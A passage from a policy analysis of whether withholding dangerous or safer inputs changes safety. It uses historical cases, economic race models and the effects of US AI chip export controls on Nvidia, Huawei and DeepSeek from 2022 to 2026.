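| Encryption, 1990s | Strong ciphers | Weakened American ciphers, foreign products, free software | Built weak ciphers into common software and left them there | Up to a third of secure web servers open to attack in 2015 and 2016 |
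| Aircraft parts, Iran and Russia | Approved parts and manufacturers' support | Used, smuggled or copied parts; other aircraft | Kept old aircraft flying and stripped others | Probably worse, but nobody has isolated the effect |
| Reactor fuel, since 1992 | The riskier fuel, where a safer one would work | Low-enriched fuel, or highly enriched fuel from Russia | Mostly converted or closed; FRM II kept the riskier fuel | Fewer reactors with material for a bomb |
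| Nuclear safety devices | Advanced locks, from some countries | Locally made locks, guards and procedures | Developed their own protection | Impossible to measure |

Reactor fuel is the only case in the table where the supplier withheld the dangerous version, offered a safe one, and buyers became safer. This seems to support using controls that way, but any of three other advantages could explain the better result. The United States spent decades developing the replacement fuel and helping people install it. Many of the buyers were public laboratories with no commercial rivals to worry about. Inspectors can also check compliance by measuring how enriched the uranium is.

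The selection of cases is also uneven. Writers remember the encryption rules because researchers found serious flaws fifteen years later, and NNSA has good reason to publicise its conversions. A company that dropped its product because it couldn't get a safer input would leave little trace, as would one that accepted a supplier's safety terms without complaint. These five prominent cases therefore show that refusing to supply an input can make a technology more dangerous, but not how often it does.

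A better test of the rule would be a case where a government withheld a dangerous input and had no safer one to offer. The FRM II reactor comes closest. No low-enriched fuel would work in the core its designers wanted, and they bought highly enriched fuel from another supplier.

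## Formal models of when a buyer chooses the safer input

The buyers in these cases had different substitutes and would have paid different shares of the cost of an accident. A small model with invented numbers separates the effects of these two differences on a buyer's choice.

An operator has a project worth 100 if it uses the riskier input, which carries a 5 per cent chance of an accident. The safer input costs 12 in price and lost performance, and cuts the chance to 1 per cent. An accident costs 400, some of which may fall on passengers, neighbours or other countries. Expected harm is the chance of an accident multiplied by its cost:

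- Riskier input: 5% × 400 = 20
- Safer input: 1% × 400 = 4

The operator subtracts only the part of this harm that it will have to pay for.

| Share of the loss the operator bears | Value with safer input | Value with riskier input | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 − 12 − 4 = 84 | 100 − 20 = 80 | Safer |
| Three-quarters | 100 − 12 − 3 = 85 | 100 − 15 = 85 | Either |
| Half | 100 − 12 − 2 = 86 | 100 − 10 = 90 | Riskier |
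| None | 100 − 12 = 88 | 100 | Riskier |

The safer input reduces expected harm by 16 and costs 12, so only an operator that bears more than three-quarters of the loss will buy it. Whatever the operator's share, buying the safer input leaves everyone together better off by 4.

### What denial does

If the supplier refuses to sell, an operator that bears the whole loss still has a project worth 80, so it continues with the riskier input and expected harm rises from 4 to 20. Denial stops the project only if the riskier input leaves it worthless. With these numbers, that input would need to carry a 25 per cent chance of an accident, or work so badly that the project was worth less than 20 before counting accidents. After Lakehurst, Eckener made roughly this judgement, that hydrogen passenger flights were no longer worth running.

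Denial has no effect on an operator that already prefers the riskier input, as the Zeppelin captains did by the end of 1934.

When many buyers are denied the safer input, some may give up their projects while others switch to the riskier input. Ten operators using the safer input cause a total expected harm of 40, the same as two using the riskier one. Denial therefore reduces expected harm from accidents only if more than eight of the ten give up. Even then, the benefits lost are worth 84 per abandoned project.

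### How much conditions can cost

An operator that bears the whole loss gains 4 by choosing the safer input, so it will accept conditions that cost it up to 4. In general, a buyer will accept conditions only if they cost it no more than the safer input's advantage over the best substitute. If another country sells an equally safe input for 14 instead of 12, the operator can get 82 by buying there, so the limit falls to 2. If it has no workable substitute, the limit is 84.

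The costs of all the supplier's demands count toward the same limit of 4. If a rule that keeps the input away from the buyer's army costs the buyer 3, only 1 is left for safety measures. But a safety measure can also reduce accident losses, which offsets part of its cost. If a measure costs 3 and halves the remaining chance of an accident, it saves a fully liable operator 2 in expected losses, so its net cost is 1.

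A buyer may also accept conditions and then break them. Suppose it buys a consumable input every season, and the supplier is sure to detect any breach and will then stop selling. If a condition costs 1 to meet, breaking it saves the buyer 1 now but loses it an advantage of 3 in every later season. If a condition costs 3 to meet, breaking it saves 3 now and loses only 1 a season, so the buyer has reason to comply only if it expects more than three further seasons. The threat of a cutoff is therefore weakest for the most demanding conditions, and it is weaker still for a durable input, which the buyer doesn't have to replace every season.

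### Liability and supply

The operator that bears half the loss would not buy the safer input even if it were sold without conditions, so easier access changes nothing. Raising its share of the loss above three-quarters would make it switch, cutting expected harm from 20 to 4. A subsidy of more than 4 would have the same effect. But if the safer input is not for sale, even an operator that bears the whole loss continues with the riskier one.

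Competition weakens the effect of liability. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies whose research could cause a catastrophe that ruins all of them. Each company wants to reach the most advanced AI first, and considers only its own share of the danger it adds. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent if the companies race and 4.1 per cent if one rule sets the pace for all three.

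Gan then removes the two causes of racing in each order and averages the results. The contest for the prize accounts for 65 per cent of the gap, and the uncounted danger accounts for the other 35 per cent. If racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead, the contest's share falls to 44 per cent. Making companies pay for all the danger they cause would therefore help, but they would still have a strong reason to hurry. The starting figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than from measurements.

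Penalties can also be too strong. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (Han et al., 2020) presents an evolutionary model of an AI race in which highly effective punishment suppresses useful innovation when the risk of disaster is low compared with the speed gained by ignoring precautions.

### Buyers in a race

A race gives the buyer another reason to refuse the safer input. Suppose the fully liable operator receives the 100 only if it finishes before a rival. If the safer input's lower performance reduces the operator's chance of winning by more than 4 percentage points, the operator's expected loss is more than 4, so it chooses the riskier input.

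*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduces a model of this problem that later researchers have extended. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

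If no team knows any capabilities, including its own, each weighs a small cut in safety as follows:

- The cut raises its chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e.
- It also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway.

The two effects balance when s × e/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and both μ and e equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. Halving the enmity between the two teams reduces it to zero. If the two teams instead keep the original enmity but learn their own capabilities, or each other's as well, the chance of disaster rises from 50 per cent to two-thirds.

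The model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins, but Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck to a race between two states in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance greatly improves a state's chance of winning. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners improves a state's chance of winning by more. The race is safer when capabilities are public knowledge than when they are private, unless decisiveness is high.

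Their results include a good argument for denial. In an extremely decisive race with public information, the leader's safety level equals the capability gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity of 0.9, widening the gap from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the leader's safety from one-third to two-thirds. An export control that holds back the follower could therefore allow the leader to take more care.

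But the follower in this example is only a tenth as safe as the leader. That hardly matters in the basic model, because only the winner uses the technology. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's choices also affect the risk of disaster, the race became more dangerous. This version seems more realistic, because a country cut off from advanced chips can still use the AI it builds.

Experimental evidence also suggests that followers take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead. They often chose it even in the version with the highest private risk. Players in a laboratory game are a poor guide to how a government or a large company would behave, but the result is a reason to doubt that a follower will become more careful after a setback.

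Researchers disagree about whether the fear of catastrophe restrains a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that it does not, because a catastrophe would hurt every player equally whoever caused it, so it doesn't affect each player's choice between waiting and deploying. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that it can restrain two firms that are able to adjust their speed at any time. When the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome. At intermediate levels either racing or restraint can be stable, and when the danger is high only restraint is.

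One player's restraint helps only if it reduces the total danger, and it doesn't if a rival will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on how far the most advanced firm has moved beyond what safety research can handle, so a leader that pauses makes both firms safer.

### Compute prices and the safety tax

In these race models, capability is given, but AI developers have to buy much of it as compute. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask how the price of compute affects safety. Each developer chooses how much compute to buy and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance improves its chance of winning the race but can make safety harder to achieve. This added difficulty is part of the "safety tax", the extra cost of building a safe system instead of an unsafe one.

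The model describes the trade-off with two equations:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is. α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with compute, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer buys four times as much compute but splits it between safety and performance in the same proportions as before. Performance doubles. The extra safety compute alone would double safety, but when θ is 2, the doubled performance also divides safety by four, so safety halves. Odds of 9 to 1 against disaster fall to 4.5 to 1, and the chance of disaster rises from 10 to 18 per cent. When θ is 0.5, safety rises by about 41 per cent. If developers are identical,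 raising the price of compute makes disaster less likely only when θ is greater than α/β.

Compute is therefore a safer input only when safety keeps up with performance. Jensen and colleagues cite some evidence that safety measures improve with scale on particular tests, but this evidence does not establish the value of θ for the most advanced systems.

In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a very large discount on compute for only one developer makes disaster almost impossible, because its rivals can't compete and it can afford to spend heavily on safety. A smaller discount can make disaster more likely. An export control also makes compute relatively cheaper for one side, by raising the other side's cost. By analogy, a partial control could be more dangerous than either no control or a very strict one, though the model covers discounts rather than controls.

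They also found that when two developers differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, giving the discount to the less worried one is often safer. The more careful developer keeps much of its safety spending even when it falls behind, while the other cuts back on safety. This is an argument for supplying a reckless rival, but other versions of the model give the opposite result. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying compute discounts in return for safety commitments, a form of conditional supply.

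The conclusions were checked by solving many numerical examples, which does not prove that they hold in every case. Developers in the model also cannot leave the race or enter it later.

### Taking more risk with a safer input

Risk compensation means taking more risks because a safety measure has made them less dangerous. It differs from moral hazard, in which people take risks because someone else will bear the losses.

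Suppose the operator in the small model can work the project harder, for example by flying in worse weather. This adds 10 to the project's value but triples the chance of an accident. With the riskier input, expected harm would rise by 40, from 20 to 60, so a fully liable operator would not do it. With the safer input, expected harm would rise by only 8, from 4 to 12, so the operator would. Switching to the safer input then reduces expected harm by 8, from 20 to 12, instead of by 16. The safer input would be worse than the riskier one only if the operator used it in ways that made an accident more than five times as likely as before.

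The supplier could forbid the harder use. The safer input would then be worth 2 less to the operator, but its value of 84 would still exceed the substitute's 80. Supplying the safer input with a condition on its use can therefore work better than supplying it without one.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises a review by Hedlund, who found that in some settings, but not others, people respond to a safety measure by taking more risks. Whether they do depends on how visible the measure is, how effective they think it is, whether they have a reason to change their behaviour and how much control they have. Everyone aboard the US Navy's airships knew about the helium, but the Navy's storm losses are weak evidence that it made crews bolder, since the Shenandoah's captain had objected to his last flight.

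Competition can make the effect stronger. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that decide whether to deploy a technology before they have learned to control its risks. If they are not deploying the most dangerous versions, making those versions safer can persuade them to do so. The added deployment can cancel the safety benefit or even raise the total risk.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, making it less dangerous to run ahead of safety research favours racing, but speeding up that research favours restraint, because a firm that pauses then has a shorter wait. Helping a rival contain accidents and helping it learn faster about safety could therefore have opposite effects on the race.

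A safety rule for one company can also change what another does. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general-purpose AI developer and a specialist company that adapts its product. One of the researchers explains in Fast Company Middle East that when rules apply only to the specialist, it does more safety work but the developer may do less, so the final product may be no safer. A supplier that imposes safety terms on its buyers might likewise do less safety work itself.

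### Why a supplier may want an unsafe rival

Now suppose the supplier has a stake in whether the buyer succeeds. It would bear 100 of the loss from the buyer's accident, but would lose 150 if the buyer's project succeeded. Selling the safer input lowers the chance of an accident by 4 percentage points and raises the chance of success by the same amount. This reduces the supplier's expected loss from an accident by 4 but increases its expected loss from the buyer's success by 6. Before counting any profit from the sale, the supplier is therefore better off if the buyer uses the riskier input.

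With these payoffs, a supplier wants its rival to be safer only if the rival's accident would hurt the supplier more than the rival's success would. For the United States, an unauthorised Soviet nuclear launch would clearly have met that condition, but the loss of a German airship might not have.

Most of the race models rule out the opposite case, in which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. Armstrong and colleagues limit enmity to 1, the point at which a team considers the two equally bad, and Emery-Xu and colleagues use the same limit. That limit is reasonable for a catastrophe that would destroy everyone, but less so for accidents that mainly hurt the rival's own citizens. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a milder conflict, in which governments value relative capability above absolute safety, and any country that slows down to be safer becomes less secure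 while its opponent continues.

A bargain may avoid the problem. In *The IAEA Solution*, the leader shares some technical discoveries if the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. According to Jensen and colleagues, the leader has a reason to make this offer when the two are not too close in capability. The follower gets useful knowledge and the leader has one less competitor, so the leader can benefit without caring about the follower's safety for its own sake.

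### Models of export controls

Economic models of export controls generally measure growth, trade and security rather than accidents. *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade* finds no reason for the United States to restrict technology exports unless governments give weight to national security. Ma, Wang and Zhu (2026) estimate that American controls slow technological progress in both the United States and China, because China receives less knowledge and American companies do less research. Slower progress could leave more time for safety work, but they do not show that anyone would use the time that way.

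*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) addresses safety more directly. In its model, a follower is six months behind the leader and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader paused. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, as a rough stand-in for hardware restrictions, extends this to 13.5 months. If the leader still pauses for 12 months, the cut lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 29 to 28 per cent. If the leader uses the extra time for a longer pause with more safety research, the chance falls to 24 per cent, so most of the benefit depends on how the leader uses that time.

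Those figures hold only if the danger ends when either country completes the most advanced AI. If the follower keeps going until it completes its own, the chance of catastrophe is 94 per cent even after the leader's longest pause. It falls to 62 per cent if the follower's safety research becomes as productive as the leader's, and to 47 per cent if the follower instead adopts half of the leader's safety progress. The case for sharing safety knowledge therefore depends heavily on whether the leader's winning would protect everyone from the follower's AI.

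Gan's model fixes the follower's safety effort in advance, so the follower cannot respond to an export control by testing its AI models less. That response is the main worry behind the helium analogy, and Gan's model cannot be used to estimate how likely it is.

### What the models cannot settle

Small changes to the invented numbers can reverse the buyer's choice. If the safer input cost 17 instead of 12, even a fully liable operator would refuse it, because it reduces expected harm by only 16. Nobody has measured the equivalent figures for AI, such as how much a secure chip or a model's safeguards reduce the chance of a catastrophe. A formal model can therefore show which quantities matter, but not whether an actual buyer would choose the safer input.

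The small model also treats the substitute as fixed, but a buyer who is refused the safer input has a reason to improve the substitute. A denial that looks harmless after one year may therefore do harm over ten. The race models leave this out as well, since Emery-Xu and colleagues hold budgets and participation fixed, and Gan assumes that compute grows at a set rate whatever governments do. Estimates of how fast buyers replace a controlled input have to come from observation.

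These models also don't explain how a government reaches a decision. They treat each country as a single player with consistent aims, so they could not have predicted that Ickes alone would veto the helium sale.

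## What chip controls since 2022 have changed in AI hardware and training

Chip controls now provide four years of evidence on how buyers replace a controlled input. American officials have revised the limits several times since October 2022, and Nvidia, Huawei and Chinese AI developers have changed their designs in response.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began in October 2022 with controls on advanced chips and on the equipment for making them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives the aim as limiting China's use of advanced computing for military modernisation, nuclear weapons development, intelligence and surveillance. A chip needed a licence for China, which BIS would usually refuse, if it met both of these conditions:

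- **Calculating speed:** its score was at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.
- **Link speed:** it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, not counting memory.

Developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a fast chip with a slow link spends much of its time waiting for data.

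In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed condition, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to restrict a chip. BIS also added a test of performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. It said this test was meant to prevent workarounds, such as splitting one forbidden chip into several small ones. A chip that scored 2,400 on 400 square millimetres would have a density of 6, just over the strictest limit of 5.92. BIS said it extended the controls because some chips below the old limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily.

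The Biden administration's last major step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have sorted all countries into tiers for chip licensing and controlled the parameters of some AI models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

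In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, or any chip with similar memory or link speed. That summer President Trump lifted the ban after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In January 2026 BIS loosened the controls further and began reviewing sales of the much faster H200 case by case, with limits on calculating speed and memory speed.

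| Date | What officials measured | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Calculating speed and link speed together | Stopped sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China |
| October 2023 | Calculating speed, alone or relative to chip area | Stopped sales of the A800 and H800 |
| January 2025 | Amount of compute by destination | Never enforced |
| April 2025 | Memory speed and link speed | Stopped the H20 until the summer |
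| January 2026 | Calculating speed and memory speed | Allowed case-by-case sales of the H200 |
| November 2026 | Total compute that a data centre provides to Chinese companies | Required licences for large-scale remote access |

The newest rule covers chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. It applies when a data centre, or a group of linked ones, gives them access to chips with a combined score above 12 million. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the limits on shipments.

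None of these thresholds measured safety. A chip gets the same score whether its buyer tests a model for months or releases it untested. The Diffusion Rule came closest to regulating AI models themselves, but officials would have selected models by the amount of compute used to train them, not by how they behaved.

### Nvidia's chips for China

Nvidia's A100 had a score of 4,992 and a link speed of 600 gigabytes a second, so it only just met both conditions in 2022. Because the controls covered only chips that met both, Nvidia could restore sales by lowering either figure, and it chose the link speed. The A800 calculated as fast as the A100 but had a link speed of 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 was a version of the H100 with its link speed cut from 900 gigabytes a second to 400.

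After BIS stopped counting link speed in 2023, Nvidia reversed its earlier trade-off and gave the H20 a fast link but a performance score of only 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the new limits began for a large chip. Nvidia also gave it faster memory than the H100's, at 4 terabytes a second, because neither the 2022 rule nor the 2023 rule counted memory speed.

That made the H20 poor for training but very good for running models. A model produces text one token, or word fragment, at a time, and the chip has to reread the model's parameters from memory for each one. Memory speed therefore often limits how fast a model can answer. Triolo writes in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that American officials realised this only after Nvidia had redesigned the chip, as running models was becoming a larger part of AI. Triolo advises companies on China and opposes broad controls,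 but the sequence of chips supports his point that fixed technical limits go out of date quickly.

### DeepSeek's software and Huawei's chips

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. To work around the slow link, its engineers limited how many servers processed each token, which reduced traffic between them. They also scheduled the work so that chips were calculating while data was in transit, and set aside part of each chip to manage the traffic. These methods recovered much of the performance that Nvidia had removed to satisfy the 2022 rule.

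Shortages forced Huawei to change its chip designs. Its previous flagship, the 910C, had two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them reportedly made by the Taiwanese company TSMC. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, the newer Ascend 950 has two pieces of about 400 square millimetres each. It depends much more on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer with less advanced equipment. Smaller pieces are less likely to contain defects, so SMIC can make more usable ones.

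High-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that leading AI chips use, was scarcer still. Huawei therefore made two versions of the 950:

- The **950PR** probably uses cheaper, slower memory and moves 1.6 terabytes a second. It is meant for reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation but less memory traffic.
- The **950DT** uses the scarce fast memory and moves 4 terabytes a second, which suits the slower work of producing the answer.

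Huawei also makes up for its weaker chips by linking more of them together. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384, compared with 72 in Nvidia's equivalent.

DeepSeek has helped make Huawei's Ascend chips useful. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe an exchange in which Huawei provides hardware that DeepSeek can buy, and DeepSeek provides demanding models and the engineers to adapt them. In September 2026 DeepSeek released Huawei versions of six of its software tools. On 1 December it published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reported in *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026) that, with prompts averaging 98,000 tokens, half the answers began within 0.28 seconds and the model then produced about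 138 tokens a second. That is fast enough for an ordinary commercial service, and the system was already handling heavy user traffic.

Training is harder to move to Chinese chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an earlier report from Shan and Patel's research firm, says that using Huawei chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reports that by June 2026 engineers had used Huawei chips to refine a DeepSeek model, but that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training in general.

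### What would have happened anyway

Nvidia's slower chips are the clearest effect of the controls, because the company had no other reason to make them. DeepSeek's efficiency is harder to attribute. According to the Phoenix report, Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of another Chinese AI company, credits the team's background in quantitative trading, where engineers routinely get more speed from their hardware. He also says Huang visited DeepSeek to ask its engineers about a data-transfer bottleneck in Nvidia's chips. Efficient training saves money for any developer, so DeepSeek would probably have done some of this work with unrestricted chips, though it would have had less reason to design around a link of 400 gigabytes a second.

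China's effort to replace American chips also began before 2022. The United States put Huawei on its trade blacklist in May 2019, which Phoenix describes as the moment many Chinese technology companies first understood how exposed they were. Huawei would have wanted its own supply even without the AI chip rules. Some of its plans, such as larger chip packages and stacked layers of circuits, are standard in the industry, and Nvidia is pursuing them too.

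China has since discouraged purchases of chips that the United States allowed. After Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in 2025 that the United States wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology, Chinese officials told companies not to buy the H20, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). China has also restricted imports of the H200. But it might not have done this if the United States had never cut off its access to chips.

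The controls probably had their largest effect on Huawei's customer base, giving the company a large home market and a demanding customer in DeepSeek. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. With unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips, DeepSeek would have had much less reason to have its engineers work on Huawei's.

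The controls also limited what Huawei could sell in China. American restrictions on manufacturing equipment prevent SMIC from matching TSMC's latest processes, which fit about twice as many transistors into the same area. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has postponed sales abroad because it cannot meet demand at home. The Zeppelin company, by contrast, never had a shortage of hydrogen, its substitute for helium.

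### How good the substitute is in late 2026

The Ascend 950 scores about 8,000 on the scale the United States used in 2022 to limit the speed of chips exported to China, so China now makes a chip well above that limit. But the leading chips have improved more. The 950 is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, and less than a sixth as fast as Nvidia's B300. Epoch AI expects the gap per chip to reach a factor of about 17.5 in 2027.

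The 950DT's lower price reduces its disadvantage. If a 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, and a B300 costs $40,000, the B300 does 3.4 times as much calculation per dollar. Both chips have the same memory speed per dollar, and memory speed matters more than calculation speed for some of the work of running models. Nvidia's real advantage is probably larger than these figures because its software is better.

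Quantity matters as much as quality. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025:

- 750,000 of the 950PR, with the slower memory
- 430,000 of the 910C, with foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled
- 240,000 of the 950DT, with Chinese fast memory
- 80,000 of the 950DT, with smuggled memory

Huawei's chips would together provide as much compute as 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's 2026 output would equal 23 million H100s, so Huawei's total is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. About a third of Huawei's chips depend on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of that memory to run out this year. With only Chinese-made fast memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

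A single large site shows a similar gap. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They measured the cooling equipment visible in satellite images to calculate how much heat it could remove, and therefore how much power the computers could use. They then used Huawei's sales over time to estimate which chips the site contains. They estimate that its computing capacity is equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Their search of Chinese sites found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

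Chinese developers have Nvidia chips as well as Huawei's. Several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s in 2026, and another 600,000 were still in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong would provide roughly two-thirds as much compute as Huawei's production for the year.

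Chinese AI models are much closer to American ones than the difference in chips would suggest. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted in spring 2025 that Chinese models would likely match American capabilities that year, although the United States had far more compute. They fell slightly short. Parekh (2026), in the technology newsletter *AI*, relays an estimate that DeepSeek researchers made in an internal discussion in October 2026, which put the best Chinese models three to six months behind the best American ones. The researchers had no obvious reason to exaggerate their own lag.

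The lag is so short partly because Chinese developers used smuggled Nvidia chips as well as Chinese ones, rented Nvidia chips abroad, and trained their models on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, got most of its access to Nvidia chips through foreign data centres, which were vital to training its Kimi K3 model in summer 2026. The lag of three to six months therefore reflects how Chinese developers did under controls they could partly get around.

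The United States and its AI companies are now closing these routes. Anthropic and OpenAI began policing distillation more aggressively in September 2026, and the rule on remote access took effect in November. DeepSeek's researchers thought the lag could grow to nine months if distillation became impossible. Moonshot has already dropped a planned $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

### Denial as a safety measure

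Denying compute is easier to defend than denying helium. When the United States refused to sell helium, Germany lost protection from fire but kept an airship that could fly just as far. When it refuses to sell AI chips, a Chinese developer loses some of its ability to build powerful models, along with any safety work it would have done with the extra compute. The developer can run fewer calculations, but a Huawei chip is no more dangerous per calculation than an Nvidia chip.

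Denying a buyer chips can therefore reduce danger even when the buyer has a substitute, as long as the substitute provides less compute. If dangerous abilities, such as planning cyberattacks or helping to design biological weapons, appear only in models trained with a great deal of compute, a developer with less will reach them later. The delay gives other people time to fix vulnerable software and develop better safeguards. A developer with less compute can also run fewer copies of such a model, which limits how many attacks the model could support at a time.

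The controls may be withholding a large amount of computing power from China. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips and cites expert estimates that a leading model could need millions by 2030. Huawei's 2026 output would match the computing power of fewer than a million H100s. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more AI compute than it could make itself until at least 2028. The council bases its case on keeping the American lead, not on safety, but the same figures support the safety argument because they suggest that the controls withhold the equivalent of several years of Chinese production.

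The controls' weakness is that they have caused little delay so far. A 25-fold difference in annual chip production has coincided with a lag of only months, partly because the follower has other sources of compute and partly because it can learn from the leader's published methods and models. The lag may grow if the new restrictions work, but even nine months is a short time to develop safeguards against a new kind of attack. As in Gan's model, the benefit also depends on whether the leader uses the time for safety research.

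Denying China chips also does not reduce the danger from American models, which usually reach a new ability first. It is best suited to dangers that come specifically from Chinese use, such as the military uses that BIS listed in 2022, or from Chinese companies releasing open-weight models.

### Whether safety work is cut first

The main objection is that a developer short of compute will not cut all its work equally. More capable models bring in customers, while most safety work brings in little revenue, so the developer may protect capability work and cut safety work. This would resemble the helium case, because the controls would reduce safety more than capability.

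How plausible this is depends on the kind of safety work. Testing a finished model on a set of questions takes very little compute compared with training it, so a shortage of chips is a poor excuse for skipping basic tests. But using a second model to monitor every conversation takes compute from paying users for as long as the service runs, so a company that cannot serve all its customers has a real reason to drop the monitoring.

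Engineers' time may be as scarce as chips. According to Triolo, DeepSeek had 139 engineers and researchers when it released its R1 model in January 2025, while OpenAI had more than 1,000 research staff. Adapting six software tools to Huawei's chips must have taken a considerable part of such a small team's time. Without that work, though, DeepSeek might have spent the time on better models rather than on safety.

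Direct evidence would show what share of compute a developer spent on safety before and after it lost access to chips. Epoch AI estimates how much compute Chinese companies can get, but not how they divide it. Safety test scores alone cannot show this either, since a developer that lacks chips and one that has little interest in safety could both score poorly.

The model by Jensen and colleagues can at least show how large the cut to safety would have to be. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute, uses 5 of them for safety, and faces a 10 per cent chance of disaster. As in the earlier example, safety and performance each grow with the square root of compute, and doubling performance makes safety four times as hard to achieve. An export control halves the developer's compute to 50 units.

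| Share of compute spent on safety after the control | Units for safety | Units for performance | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent, as before | 2.5 | 47.5 | 7.3 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 1 | 49 | 11.4 per cent |

With these invented numbers, denial reduces the danger unless the developer cuts safety's share from 5 per cent to below about 2.6 per cent. If the difficulty of safety rises more slowly with performance, a smaller cut makes denial harmful. When doubling performance only doubles the difficulty, denial doesn't change the chance of disaster if the share stays at 5 per cent, and any cut makes disaster more likely.

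## Safety tests of the AI models people use when American ones are withheld

A chip shortage can affect safety by changing what a developer builds, while withholding a finished AI model affects it by changing what people use instead. An American model with good safeguards is a safer input only if its likely replacement is more dangerous. Since 2025, several groups have tested possible replacements.

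### The argument from displacement

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that people who cannot get an advanced model through a supervised service turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud companies and providers outside Western regulation. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can do neither for a downloaded copy. A restriction may therefore leave governments knowing less about how people use AI without making that use much safer. Gomes expects fewer people to turn to these other sources when a restriction comes with a supervised alternative, such as subsidised access to a monitored cloud service.

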